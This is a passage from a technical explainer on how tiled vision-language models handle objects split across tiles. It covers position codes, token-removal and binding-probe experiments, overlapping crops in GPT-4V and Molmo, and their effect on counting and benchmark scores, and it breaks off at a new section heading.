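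Studies of position codes support the same conclusion. *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (2025) concluded that the codes in the vision encoder matter substantially more for spatial understanding than those in the language model. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by mirroring the encoder's horizontal position codes while leaving every pixel in place. Three models then gave the answer they would give for a flipped picture on 84% to 93% of left-right questions. Some of those changes probably came from disruption alone, because other rearrangements of the codes also flipped many answers. Mirroring the language model's position numbers changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the flipped picture, even for InternVL3 with its normal tiling.

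The encoder's position codes restart in every tile, so a star in the top left tile and a star in the bottom right tile can have the same codes. This would be a problem for a tiled model on ShapeGrid. To tell the stars apart, its language model needs the thumbnail, the order of the tiles or the markers between them.

Token order may be a weak substitute for the encoder's codes. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that reordering the image tokens while keeping those codes intact changed left-right answers no more than a control along the other axis did. When they removed the encoder's horizontal codes, accuracy on left-right questions fell to near chance, though they don't rule out a weak contribution from the language model. Their main tests used pictures encoded in one piece, so these tests don't measure how well a model uses the order of separate tiles.

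### Why the corners might be spared

None of these experiments explains why the tiled model does well at the corners. The simplest conjecture is that it represents the position of each tile only roughly.

Suppose the model estimates the target's column and row separately, each with some error. A target in the left column can slip in only one direction, towards the middle, because an error the other way still leaves it on the left. A target in the middle column can slip either way. If the chance of slipping in a given direction is q, the model gets an outer column right with probability 1 − q and the middle column with probability 1 − 2q. The same goes for rows. A corner square is in an outer column and an outer row, while a side square is in the middle of one or the other:

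$$A_{\text{corner}} = (1-q)^2 \qquad A_{\text{side}} = (1-q)(1-2q)$$

With q at 0.1, the model is right 81% of the time at the corners and 72% on the sides. A model with very little blur would be about equally accurate everywhere, like the whole-image model. On this account, any vague sense of position would produce the cross on this question, with or without tiles.

Tiling could cause the blur through the position codes. Suppose the target is directly above the pentagram but slightly left of centre in its tile. The codes then place it slightly to the left of the pentagram, and a model that gives them too much weight might answer "upper left". If the target were at the upper left corner instead, the same shift would not make that answer wrong.

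A preference for diagonal answers would also produce a cross. If the model tends to choose "upper right" or "lower left" when it is unsure, it will be right more often at the corners without seeing them any better. The released answers could help to distinguish this explanation from blur. If blur is the cause, wrong answers for corner targets should mostly be neighbouring sides, such as "above" for "upper left", whereas a preference for diagonals should mostly produce other corners.

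The vocabulary itself probably doesn't explain the cross. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2024) tested models on text alone and found the opposite pattern, with higher accuracy on north, south, east and west than on the directions in between.

### MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Qwen2.5-VL

The researchers then looked for the same weakness in two released models: MiniCPM-o 2.6, which uses tiles, and Qwen2.5-VL, which doesn't. Because these models are stronger, the researchers made the question harder by allowing the target to be in any of the nine squares, including the centre, and asking for its row and column. Qwen2.5-VL was accurate in every position, but MiniCPM-o 2.6 was significantly less accurate in the top and right positions.

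*LLaVA-UHD v3* treats this as the same bias and concludes that even large-scale training doesn't remove it. But the top and right make up at most half of a cross. The blur explanation fits no better, since it predicts the lowest accuracy in the centre, where the model can misjudge both the row and the column in either direction. A different question may produce a different pattern, or MiniCPM-o 2.6 may have a position bias of its own.

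The objects may not have stayed whole for this model either. MiniCPM models apply LLaVA-UHD's rule with an encoder input of 448 pixels. For a picture 1,008 pixels on a side, the rule gives about six tiles, in a grid of two by three or three by two. Either grid has a boundary through the middle of the picture, which would cut many of the objects in the middle column or the middle row. Cuts there wouldn't account for errors in both the top and right positions, but they mean the check no longer isolates relations between whole objects.

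The two models had almost the same average on OpenCompass, a collection of general benchmarks (70.2 for MiniCPM-o 2.6 and 70.9 for Qwen2.5-VL), so they probably don't differ much in general ability. They may still differ in how well they locate things. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) presents accurate localisation with boxes and points as a standout feature of the model, and naming a row and column is a closely related skill. The models also differ in their encoders and training data. The pair trained for ShapeGrid is therefore much better evidence about tiling, despite its unequal first stage.

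Qwen2.5-VL also differs less from tiling models than the comparison implies. To save computation, most layers of its encoder let patches attend only within small windows, and only four layers connect the whole image. When Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the position codes one group of layers at a time, the effect on left-right answers came from those four layers, mostly from the last. An encoder may therefore need only a few layers that connect distant parts of an image to represent how those parts are arranged.

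## Which tokens carry a cut object and what joins its parts

To test which visual tokens a model's answer depends on, researchers can remove an object's tokens and check whether the model can still name the object. This is more direct than using EntityGrid-QA or ShapeGrid, which measure the model's answers and can't show which tokens those answers depend on. ShapeGrid's attention map can't show this either.

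Researchers have done this with a model that doesn't tile. The result is harder to interpret in a tiled model, because the language model receives an object cut in two as two halves, one from each tile, and as a small whole copy from the thumbnail.

### Removing an object's tokens in LLaVA-1.5

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, which encodes the whole image as 576 tokens. They took simple photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined the objects, and chose one small object in each. A model can sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, such as a keyboard from a desk. To rule this out, the researchers kept only the 4,318 photographs in which the model named the object before they covered it with noise but not after.

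They then replaced selected visual tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 other images, before the tokens entered the language model. Replacing tokens instead of deleting them keeps the sequence the same length. The model had to describe the image, answer yes or no when asked whether the object was there, or answer one of 100 handpicked questions such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong.

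| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's and one ring of neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| The object's and two rings | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Those with the most influence on a "yes" | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Those with unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

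Replacing random tokens controls for the damage that any replacement does. A stricter control replaces the most influential tokens, which are chosen by a standard attribution method that estimates how much each token contributes to the answer "yes". Replacing the tokens with unusually long vectors tests a rival idea, that a few background tokens store a summary of the whole image. This did little damage, while replacing the object's own region did more damage than either control.

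Some of these figures probably come from far fewer than 4,318 photographs. Apart from the random-token results, every figure in the description and yes-or-no columns is a rounded multiple of 1/39, which suggests a sample of 39. The gap between 72% and 49% would then be nine photographs. The ordering was the same in a second model, LLaVA-Phi, with losses of 83% and 61% on descriptions and 86% and 27% on yes-or-no questions.

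In LLaVA-1.5, adding one ring of neighbours more than doubled the loss in all three tests. Attention inside the encoder probably spread information about the object into the surrounding tokens, though some of those tokens may have contained the object's edges. In a tiled model, this spreading stops at the tile boundary.

### What the tokens contain and how the answer reads them

Neo and colleagues also used the logit lens, a method that converts a token's vector at any layer of the language model into the vocabulary entry it most resembles. In 170 photographs with large objects, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens matched its name at the best layer, usually about three quarters of the way through the model. Some tokens matched details, such as the diamond pattern on a sweater. In Qwen2-VL-2B the share was only 6.5%, so a token that doesn't match the object's name may still carry information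 about the object.

The logit lens could help show whether the halves of a cut object, such as a dog, have been joined. In a model that lists the tiles in order and puts the thumbnail last, the left half's tokens can't receive information from the right half or the thumbnail. If the logit lens matches them to the word "dog", the left half must have been enough to identify the animal, perhaps with help from earlier parts of the picture. The right half's tokens can receive information from the left half's. If they match "dog" only when the left half is present, information has crossed the tile boundary inside the language model.

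The model produces its answer from the last token of the prompt. Neo and colleagues blocked that token's attention to the object's tokens and the ring of tokens around them. Blocking it in every layer left 67% of the original performance on the open questions, whereas replacing the same tokens left 13%, so much of the information must reach the answer indirectly. *What's in the Image?* (2024) identifies one such route, in which models compress image information into the tokens of the question and can describe a picture from those alone.

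*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* shows that an experiment can make such an indirect route look important even when the model doesn't normally use it. When Qwen3-VL-4B named objects in photographs, its answers normally came straight from the image tokens. Giving the question's tokens the contents they would have had with a different picture changed only 3.3% of the answers. But when the researchers replaced the photograph with noise and restored only the question's tokens to their original contents, the model still named 81.9% of the objects.

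Neo and colleagues' replacement avoids this problem because it removes the information before the question's tokens can copy it. In a tiled model, the thumbnail creates a similar problem that replacement at the input doesn't solve.

### A removal test for an object cut in two

Suppose a tile boundary runs through a dog, and removing both halves from the tiles lowers accuracy by only 5 points. The halves could still hold a lot of information, because the thumbnail still shows the whole dog. Removing the dog from only the thumbnail might also lower accuracy by 5 points, because the tiles still show both halves. If removing the dog from both the tiles and the thumbnail lowers accuracy by 85 points, then either source is nearly enough on its own, which removing one at a time doesn't reveal.

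A proper test therefore has to remove every combination. One design starts with pictures in which the model names the dog correctly when all tokens are present.

| Tokens replaced | What remains of the dog | If the model names the dog | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail | Both halves | It can do without the small whole copy | The two halves aren't enough |
| Left half | Right half and thumbnail | It can do without the left half, which may still hold useful information | The left half supplies something the rest lacks |
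| Right half | Left half and thumbnail | It can do without the right half, which may still hold useful information | The right half supplies something the rest lacks |
| Both halves | Thumbnail | The thumbnail is enough | The answer needs detail from the tiles |
| Thumbnail and left half | Right half | The right half is enough | The right half isn't enough |
| Thumbnail and right half | Left half | The left half is enough | The left half isn't enough |
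| All three | Nothing | Other tokens hold the information, or the model is guessing | The removal worked |

The best evidence that the model joins the halves comes from pictures in which it fails with either half alone but succeeds with both, with the thumbnail copy removed in all three tests. Suppose the left half alone is enough in 40% of pictures and the right half alone is enough in 40%, and these groups share 20% of pictures, in which either half would do. At least one half is then enough in 60% of pictures. If the model names the object in 80% of pictures when it has both halves, it must have combined them in at least 20%.

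A model might combine evidence from both halves of an object without recognising that they belong together. Each half of a dog might make the answer "dog" a little more likely, and the two together might be enough to produce it. Asking how many dogs there are would help to show whether the model represents the halves as one dog. Characters cut by the boundary are also a useful test. The right half of an 8 looks much like a 3, so a model that reads the 8 correctly without the thumbnail has probably used both halves.

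The object's region should include a ring of neighbouring tokens in each tile and in the thumbnail, because the ring mattered so much in LLaVA-1.5. A thumbnail token covers more of the picture than a tile token, so removing the dog from the thumbnail may also remove its surroundings. The control should replace the same number of random tokens in the same tile or thumbnail. The resamplers in Monkey and LLaVA-UHD mix information from the whole tile, so their output tokens don't correspond to fixed places, and the replacement has to happen before the resampler.

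Even the full set of removals shows only what the model can do without. To learn what it normally uses, an experimenter could replace the thumbnail tokens that cover the dog with those from an otherwise identical picture of a cat, leaving the tiles unchanged. If the model answers "cat", it is relying on the thumbnail, and if it answers "dog", it is relying on the tiles.

A similar exchange could show where the model joins the two halves. An experimenter could remove the dog from the thumbnail, run the model once with both halves and once with only the right half, and then copy the right half's vectors from a middle layer of the first run into the second. If the model can now name the dog, the copied vectors contained information from the left half. If copying the vectors of the question's tokens works instead, the model probably combined the halves there.

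### Removing whole tiles from InternVL2

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Global Semantic-Guided Sub-image Feature Weight Allocation*, ran a coarser removal test on InternVL2-2B, which does tile. They ranked the tiles by how similar each tile's summary vector was to the thumbnail's, then removed the three most similar tiles, the next three, or the three least similar.

| Benchmark | All tiles | Without the three most similar | Without the next three | Without the three least similar |
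|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text) | 784 | 440 | 683 | 774 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 73.4 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 74.1 |
| MME (general) | 1,876 | 1,734 | 1,793 | 1,867 |
| CCBench (Chinese culture) | 74.8 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 74.1 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| HallusionBench (hallucination) | 37.9 | 35.6 | 37.1 | 37.5 |

Removing the three most similar tiles lowered the OCRBench score by 44% but the others by only 4% to 8%. Liang and colleagues don't specify whether they kept the thumbnail. If they did, the simplest explanation is that the thumbnail and the remaining tiles are enough to answer most general questions, while reading small text requires the tiles. TextVQA also involves reading, but its score fell by only 6%, perhaps because more of its text is large enough to read in the thumbnail.

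The experiment provides little evidence about cut objects, because removing a tile takes away whole objects and fragments together, and the benchmarks don't record which objects a boundary crosses. The small loss from removing the three least similar tiles could mean that few questions concern those parts of the picture, which are mostly edges and background.

Liang and colleagues used the result to build SleighVL, a version of InternVL2-2B that weights some tiles more than others. A small attention module compares the summary vectors of the tiles and the thumbnail and produces one weight for each. The model multiplies all of a tile's tokens by that tile's weight. SleighVL scored 803 on OCRBench and 75.9 on TextVQA, compared with 785 and 73.2 for the same base model fine-tuned without the module.

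SleighVL's module compares tiles with one another, but it can't join the halves of a dog split across two tiles. The comparison gives each tile's tokens only a single number, which can make the left half more prominent but can't add information about the right half to its tokens. SleighVL's gains are therefore evidence that some tiles matter more than others, and the language model still has to join the halves.

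### How a vision encoder groups the parts of an object

When an encoder processes an object in one piece, its output contains information about which patches belong together. Researchers call this grouping object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for it by training a probe, a small classifier that receives the vectors of two patches and predicts whether they come from the same object. If x and y are the two vectors, the best version computes

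$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\left(x^{\top} W_1^{\top} W_2\, y + b\right)$$

where the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the number b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. Attention also compares two tokens by multiplying their transformed vectors, so an encoder could use the same information to decide which patches should attend to each other.

The researchers trained the probe on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and left the encoders unchanged. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. The probe reached 90.2% with DINOv2-Large, an encoder trained on images without captions, and 82.9% with a large CLIP model of the kind that LLaVA-1.5 uses. It reached only 76.3% with MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing patches. This suggests that binding depends on how an encoder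 is trained, not just on its architecture.

Li and colleagues also found that the grouping in DINOv2 changed from layer to layer. In a picture with three red cars, two of them identical, and a red boat, the middle layers separated the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. If the encoders in vision-language models behave the same way, features from a late layer may show that two fragments are both car parts more reliably than they show that the fragments come from the same car.

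Patches in different tiles can't attend to each other in the encoder, so this grouping stops at the tile boundary. The vectors for the left half of a dog are the same whether the next tile contains the rest of that dog, a different dog or an empty lawn. They may record that brown fur continues to the right edge of the tile at a certain height, and the next tile's vectors may record matching fur at its left edge. Only a later part of the model could compare the two.

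Giving the encoder the question doesn't let it connect parts of an object that are in different tiles. Thirukovalluru and colleagues built an encoder whose image patches can attend to the question's words, which raised average benchmark scores by 1.5 points for a 1-billion-parameter model that used one tile per image. With several tiles, the encoder still processes each one separately, and the question's words can't carry image information between tiles because they don't take any in. A question about a dog might help the encoder notice both halves of the dog, but not that the halves are connected.

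### Distance weakens binding even without a boundary

An obvious next experiment would be to apply the probe to two patches on opposite sides of a tile boundary. A low score would not be enough to blame the boundary, because binding also weakens with distance in a single encoder pass. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a probe recognised two patches of the same object at different distances, and found that the results fit

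$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the score falls, and c is the level at which it stops falling. For a large CLIP model tested on COCO, λ was about 7.6 and c about 0.42. At a distance of 6 patches, about 45% of the part that depends on distance remains. At 24 patches, the width of a 336-pixel tile in a LLaVA model, only about 4% remains. A boundary therefore has most to destroy between patches that lie close together on either side of it. These numbers come from one layer and one type of probe, and Singal found that the rate of decline varied with the probe.

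The level c creates a second difficulty. Singal found that this part of the signal reflects the kind of object more than the individual object. The probe correctly separated patches from two different objects 12 to 13 percentage points less often when the objects belonged to the same class. A probe might therefore connect the two halves of a cut dog only because both look like parts of a dog.

A fair test would compare pairs of patches at equal distances: two from the same dog in one tile, two from the same dog in neighbouring tiles, and two from different dogs in neighbouring tiles. It should also encode the same pictures without tiling. If the probe's score for the same dog drops across the boundary only when the pictures are tiled, the boundary is the likely cause. If the probe then can't tell one cut dog from two different dogs, only the class information remains.

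The thumbnail may also help because it puts an object's parts closer together. Singal's probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects that covered two to four patches, but 61.6% on objects that covered 64 or more. The thumbnail shrinks a cut object to a few neighbouring patches, so the encoder may group its parts well there even where the details are too small to read. The language model would then have to match this small whole copy with the sharper fragments in the tiles. No measurement here tests that step, but the thumbnail could plausibly help this way as well as by supplying context.

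### How the language model keeps track of objects

The language model also does some binding itself. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL pictures of coloured shapes with a caption that listed all but one, and the model had to name the missing shape. They found that the model first works out the missing shape's position, which it represents with an internal marker they call a position ID, and then uses that position to look up the shape's colour and form.

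The researchers tested whether the model uses these markers by arranging four objects in a two-by-two grid and asking for the colour of one. Each object covered four visual tokens. Attention finds tokens by comparing a query with each token's key, so the researchers took the average difference between the keys at two places and used it to swap the markers of two objects. Swapping them in layers 21 to 28 made the model give the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases.

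Weak position IDs also cause errors. With 16 objects that shared colours and shapes, accuracy was 59%, compared with 79% when the objects were more distinct. Replacing the model's internal vector with the average vector for the same target position in pictures with more distinct objects raised accuracy to 70%, closing about half the gap.

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the work, extended the tests to seven models, including LLaVA-OneVision, which tiles large images. Editing the position IDs changed which of two animals the model described in realistic computer-generated scenes, with a success rate above 79% in every model. The test that swapped markers in the visual tokens did not include LLaVA-OneVision, and neither test compared objects on and off tile boundaries. A personal blog's *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*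 recovered most but not all of the original results. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* also included a tiling model, InternVL3.5-4B, and found broadly the same routes as in Qwen3-VL, but it treated all image tokens as one group.

Given these results, a tiled model could plausibly join a cut object by giving both halves the same position ID. Tiling makes this harder if the ID depends on the encoder's position codes, because these restart in every tile. The touching halves therefore get codes almost a full tile apart, and only the thumbnail gives them neighbouring codes.

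The language model could also match the halves by their content. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) distinguishes two ways language models link items, by their order in the sequence (such as "the second entity") and by their content. Training on images moved models towards using content. This should help with a cut object, because its halves can be hundreds of tokens apart. But matching by content would also join two different brown dogs in neighbouring tiles.

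To check which of these happens in a model that tiles, one could compare the keys for the two halves of a cut dog with the keys for two separate dogs the same distance apart. If the halves' keys differ as much as the separate dogs' keys do, the model has probably given one dog two position IDs, which could lead it to count the dog twice.

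## Overlapping tiles in GPT-4V and Molmo

If neighbouring tiles overlap, an object that one tile cuts off can still appear whole in the next. The language model then has fewer split objects to piece together, but it may receive the same object twice. GPT-4V, a closed model from OpenAI, seems to have counted some of these copies as separate objects. Molmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also uses overlapping tiles but drops the repeated features before they reach the language model.

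### Which objects stay whole

Suppose adjacent tiles overlap by o pixels, and an object w pixels wide crosses the right edge of a tile. The object starts less than w pixels before that edge, and the next tile starts o pixels before the edge. If w is no larger than o, the next tile therefore contains the object's full width. The same holds vertically, so any object no wider and no taller than o pixels is whole in at least one tile.

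Larger objects can still end up whole in no tile. Take an object wider than o but no wider than a tile, at a random position in a picture W pixels wide with K columns. The chance that no column contains its full width is

$$p = \frac{(K-1)(w-o)}{W-w}$$

Setting o to zero gives the earlier formula for tiles that don't overlap. In the same picture with the same number of columns, an overlap of 50 pixels halves the risk for an object 100 pixels wide and removes it for one 50 pixels wide.

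Overlapping tiles cover less of the picture than the same number of tiles without overlap. Two 448-pixel columns that overlap by 112 pixels cover 784 pixels instead of 896. With this overlap, InternVL 1.5 would have to shrink the photograph of the shop sign by an eighth or use more tiles. Shrinking the photograph would reduce the sign's width from 112 pixels to 98, which is narrow enough for at least one tile to contain the whole sign.

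Overlapping tiles still cut some objects, because there are two tile edges wherever two columns of tiles overlap. A small object crossing one of these edges is cut in one tile but whole in the other, while an object entirely inside the strip the tiles share is whole in both. Where a vertical strip crosses a horizontal one, four tiles can contain the same object.

### Four shapes counted as eight or sixteen

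Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4V in the March 2024 paper that introduced LLaVA-UHD. They knew from OpenAI's public information that GPT-4V's high-resolution mode used a small overview of the picture and a set of 512-pixel tiles, with ⌈W/512⌉ columns and ⌈H/512⌉ rows for a picture W pixels wide and H pixels high. These formulas give the number of tiles, but not their positions when the picture's sides aren't multiples of 512.

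The researchers made pictures of four shapes and asked GPT-4V how many there were. They moved the shapes around the picture, used circles, triangles and squares in red, green and white, and asked the question 15 times for each picture.

| Answer | Share of answers | Relation to the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.2% | One too few |
| 4 | 66.1% | Correct |
| 5 | 16.6% | One too many |
| 8 | 5.2% | Double |
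| 16 | 1.9% | Four times |

Xu and colleagues then mapped the average answer by position and found a pattern of nine squares, each 256 pixels wide. The average was highest in the centre square, lower in the four squares along the sides, and closest to 4 in the corners. Answers of 8 and 16 accounted for this pattern. A few large answers can shape such a map. The 16s raised the overall average by about 0.23, while the 5s, which were far more common, raised it by only 0.17.

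They hypothesize that the tiles overlapped. Nine squares of that size make a picture 768 pixels on a side, which needs two 512-pixel tiles in each direction. If the first tile starts at the left edge and the second ends at the right edge, they share the middle 256 pixels. The centre square is in all four tiles, each side square is in two, and each corner square is in one. A model that adds up the shapes in every tile would answer 16 for the centre square, 8 for a side square and 4 for a corner square.

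Overlapping tiles fit the map better than the obvious alternatives. If the model counted the shapes once in the overview and again in the tiles, its answer would double in the corners too. A single boundary through the middle of the picture could make the model count fragments separately, but only for shapes on the boundary, not across a band 256 pixels wide. Position bias could make shapes in the centre harder to count, but there is no obvious reason it would produce exactly two or four times the true number.

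The effect was also weak. If the positions were spread evenly over the nine squares, and every 8 came from the side squares and every 16 from the centre, 8 would still make up only about 12% of the answers in the side squares, and 16 about 17% in the centre. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that doubling and quadrupling don't dominate the results, and suggest that GPT-4V's training also affects how it counts.

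The five answers in the table add up to 100%, and 6 isn't among them. A model that counted every copy would answer 6 when two of the shapes lay inside a shared strip and two outside it. Either the shapes were close enough together that this seldom happened, or GPT-4V wasn't simply adding up copies.

### Changing only the size of the picture

If the tiles overlap, the picture's size should affect the count, because it determines the number of tiles and how much they overlap. To test this, Xu and colleagues resized one picture without changing its proportions and asked 30 times at each size how many objects it contained. The typical answer changed in steps.

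| Phase | GPT-4V's answers | Explanation that Xu and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly correct | A single tile, probably with padding |
| 2 | Mostly 12 | Incomplete circles in each tile |
| 3 | A mix of 9, 12 and 16 | Overlapping tiles, for the answer 16 |

They suspect that GPT-4V pads small images in the first phase, because its answers changed noticeably with image size even in that phase. If it had enlarged every small image to 512 pixels, its answers should have been much the same throughout the phase.

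The steps are fairly good evidence that the tile grid affected GPT-4V's counting, but weaker evidence that the tiles overlapped. Only the answer 16 suggests overlap. The explanation for 12 is that GPT-4V counted pieces of circles as circles, an error that overlap should reduce. Xu and colleagues call their explanation of the phases a best guess and leave many of the results unexplained. Since GPT-4V is closed, they could infer its tiling only from its answers.

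### What OpenAI's documentation covers now

OpenAI's current guide to image inputs still uses 512-pixel tiles to count tokens for several older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. At high detail, the system first shrinks any picture that doesn't fit in a 2,048-pixel square. If the shorter side is still over 768 pixels, it shrinks the picture again until that side is 768. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 768 by 768 and needs four tiles. On GPT-4o it uses 85 base tokens plus 170 per tile, or 765 in total.

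GPT-4V's error map implies the same size, a 768-pixel square. If these models place their tiles as Xu and colleagues suppose, the overlap between two tiles covers a third of the shorter side of every large picture. The guide doesn't specify where the tiles lie, and we can't tell from token counts, because four tiles use the same number of tokens whether they overlap or contain padding.

The resizing rule also limits what can be learned by changing an image's size. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Token Usage for Images Remains Constant Regardless of Size*, a user enlarged pictures from 1,153 by 1,536 pixels to 3,756 by 5,000 and found no change in token use. The rule shrinks both sizes to about 768 by 1,023 pixels, which requires four tiles. If GPT-4V followed the same rule, enlarging a picture beyond that size would not have changed its tiles.

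For most newer models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI bills images by 32-pixel patches instead of 512-pixel tiles. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image has 1,024 patches, which OpenAI bills at 1.2 tokens each, with no separate charge for an overview. This suggests a move away from 512-pixel tiles, though a billing rule doesn't show how the encoder processes the patches. OpenAI warns that its models may count objects only approximately, so a wrong count alone isn't a sign of overlapping tiles.

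### How Molmo overlaps its crops without repeating them

In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) overlap tiles to give patches at the edge of a tile some context from across the boundary. In their example, a photograph of a bicycle with a brand name on it, the overlap means that the patches showing the name are always part of a tile in which the entire name is visible.

Molmo's crops are 336 pixels (24 patches) on a side. The paper gives the overlap as a margin of 4 patches (56 pixels). The code applies this margin to both neighbouring crops, so they share 8 patches (112 pixels). A comment in *GraspMolmo / image_preprocessing_molmo.py*, a version of the same code, describes the margins as patches to discard from the sides of the crops.

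Two side-by-side crops cover 40 columns of patches. The encoder processes columns 1 to 24 in the first crop and 17 to 40 in the second. The model then keeps columns 1 to 20 from the first crop and 21 to 40 from the second, so each part of the picture reaches the language model once at high resolution. Columns 20 and 21 still come from different crops, but the encoder processed each together with four columns from the other side of the boundary between them.

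How much this helps depends on how far an object extends past the line between columns 20 and 21:

- If the object is at most 56 pixels wide, both crops contain its full width, and all its tokens come from an encoding of the whole object.
- If it is between 56 and 112 pixels wide, at least one crop contains its full width. The tokens from the other crop may come from an encoding of only part of it.
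- If it is wider than 112 pixels, both crops may cut it.

The shop sign in the first section has two halves of 56 pixels each, so a sign of that size, cut exactly in the middle, would appear whole in both of Molmo's crops. The language model would still receive the sign's halves from separate crops, but each half's tokens could contain information about the other half. Singal also found object binding strongest at this short range.

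Position codes still restart in each crop, even when the crops overlap. Column 20 has the code for a crop's 20th column and column 21 has the code for a crop's 5th, so a mug and a key on opposite sides of the boundary can still seem to be in the wrong order.

### What the overlap added to Molmo's scores

Deitke and colleagues compared three ways of giving images to a 7-billion-parameter Molmo model, using a caption score and a benchmark average. The caption score combines precision and recall, and GPT-4o checks the model's captions against people's spoken descriptions. The benchmark average covers 11 tests of reading, counting, reasoning and general questions.

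| Input | Caption score | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture at low resolution | 46.7 | 62.8 |
| Crops without overlap | 53.4 | 75.7 |
| Crops with overlap | 54.1 | 76.9 |

Adding crops raised the benchmark average by 12.9 points, and overlapping them raised it by another 1.2. The gain from overlap is modest, but larger than the 0.3 points from training with up to 36 crops instead of 12. Deitke and colleagues report one score for each version, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference could be due to chance.

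The comparison may understate the benefit of overlap. Deitke and colleagues describe the resolution lost to overlap as slight, but the loss grows with the size of the grid. Twelve crops in a three-by-four grid cover 1,008 by 1,344 pixels without overlap and 784 by 1,008 with it, which is 42% less area. If both versions had the same limit on crops, the overlapping version did better with fewer pixels and fewer visual tokens.

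The scores don't show how much of the gain came from cut objects, since edge patches that show only background also gain context.

Molmo's counting results suggest that a change of grid can also produce wrong counts when it gives a model more crops than it was trained on. Molmo counts by pointing to each object in turn. When a model trained with up to 12 crops was tested with up to 36, its accuracy on PixMo-Count, Ai2's own counting test, fell from 85.2% to 73.9%. Repeated features can't explain the fall, because Molmo discards them. Another 3,000 training steps with up to 36 crops raised accuracy to 87.4%, so the main problem was probably the lack of such training. Unfamiliar grids could also have contributed to GPT-4V's changing answers, though they wouldn't explain why some were exactly double.

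### Overlap in later Molmo models

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the design for still images. The model uses a low-resolution copy of the picture and up to 8 overlapping crops in training, or 24 at inference. The crops are slightly larger, at 378 pixels, but the margins are still 4 patches, and the language model still receives only one version of each patch. Each video frame gets a single crop, to save computation.

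Two other changes relate to problems that Molmo had. During fine-tuning, 30% of the images with pointing annotations could have up to 24 crops, so that pointing would also work at high resolution. The language model lets image tokens attend to later image tokens, so tokens from the left half of a split object can use information from the right half.

Clark and colleagues tested this second change on models trained only on video. Without it, the average score on questions fell from 64.8 to 64.4 and the caption score from 39.5 to 38.5. Since each video frame has only one crop, these results don't show whether the change helps a model join the halves of a cut object.

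Ai2 released Molmo 3 on 3 December 2026. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes the model as adding 3D understanding while keeping its predecessor's general image and video abilities. This description does not establish whether the model's crops still overlap.

### What overlap costs

Whether overlap changes the number of visual tokens depends on what happens to the repeated features. The table, which leaves out the thumbnail, compares designs for a two-by-two grid of 336-pixel tiles, with 14-pixel patches and one visual token per two-by-two block of patches, as in Molmo.

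| Design | Size of picture in pixels | Patches in the encoder | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 672 × 672 | 2,304 | 576 |
| 112-pixel overlap, repeats kept | 560 × 560 | 2,304 | 576 |
| 112-pixel overlap, repeats dropped | 560 × 560 | 2,304 | 400 |

Keeping the repeated tokens from overlapping tiles increases the token count for a picture of a given size. The 560-pixel picture needs only 400 tokens to represent each area once, so the repeats add 176, or 44%. If GPT-4V's tiles overlap as Xu and colleagues suppose, they contain 78% more pixels in total than a 768-pixel square picture. With a fixed number of tiles, overlap leaves the token count unchanged, but the tiles cover a smaller picture.

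Molmo's method uses the same number of tokens per area as tiling without overlap and changes only the context from which the encoder computes them, so extra tokens can't explain an improvement. If a model keeps the duplicate tokens from overlapping regions, it could improve because more objects appear whole within a tile or because the language model receives more tokens.

The encoder still has to process the repeated patches before they are dropped, which limits how wide the margin can be. In a large grid, a crop with neighbours on all sides keeps only 16 by 16 of its 24 by 24 patches, so the encoder processes 2.25 patches for every one the model keeps. Doubling the margin to 8 patches would give full context to every token of an object up to 112 pixels wide, but the encoder would then process 9 patches for every one kept. Overlap is therefore practical for short words and small objects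 near a boundary, but not for an object that fills half the picture.

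## Exchanging information between tiles in TextMonkey, HiRes-LLaVA and FALCON

Overlapping tiles are guaranteed to keep an object whole only if it is no wider than the overlap. A second remedy leaves the tiles as they are and passes information between them inside the vision encoder. The features of a dog's left half can then depend on its right half, however large the dog is. Letting every patch attend to every other would achieve this, but it would require the computation that tiling is meant to avoid. TextMonkey, HiRes-LLaVA and FALCON, three research models from 2024 and 2025, connect the tiles in ways that need less computation.

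### Shifted attention windows in TextMonkey

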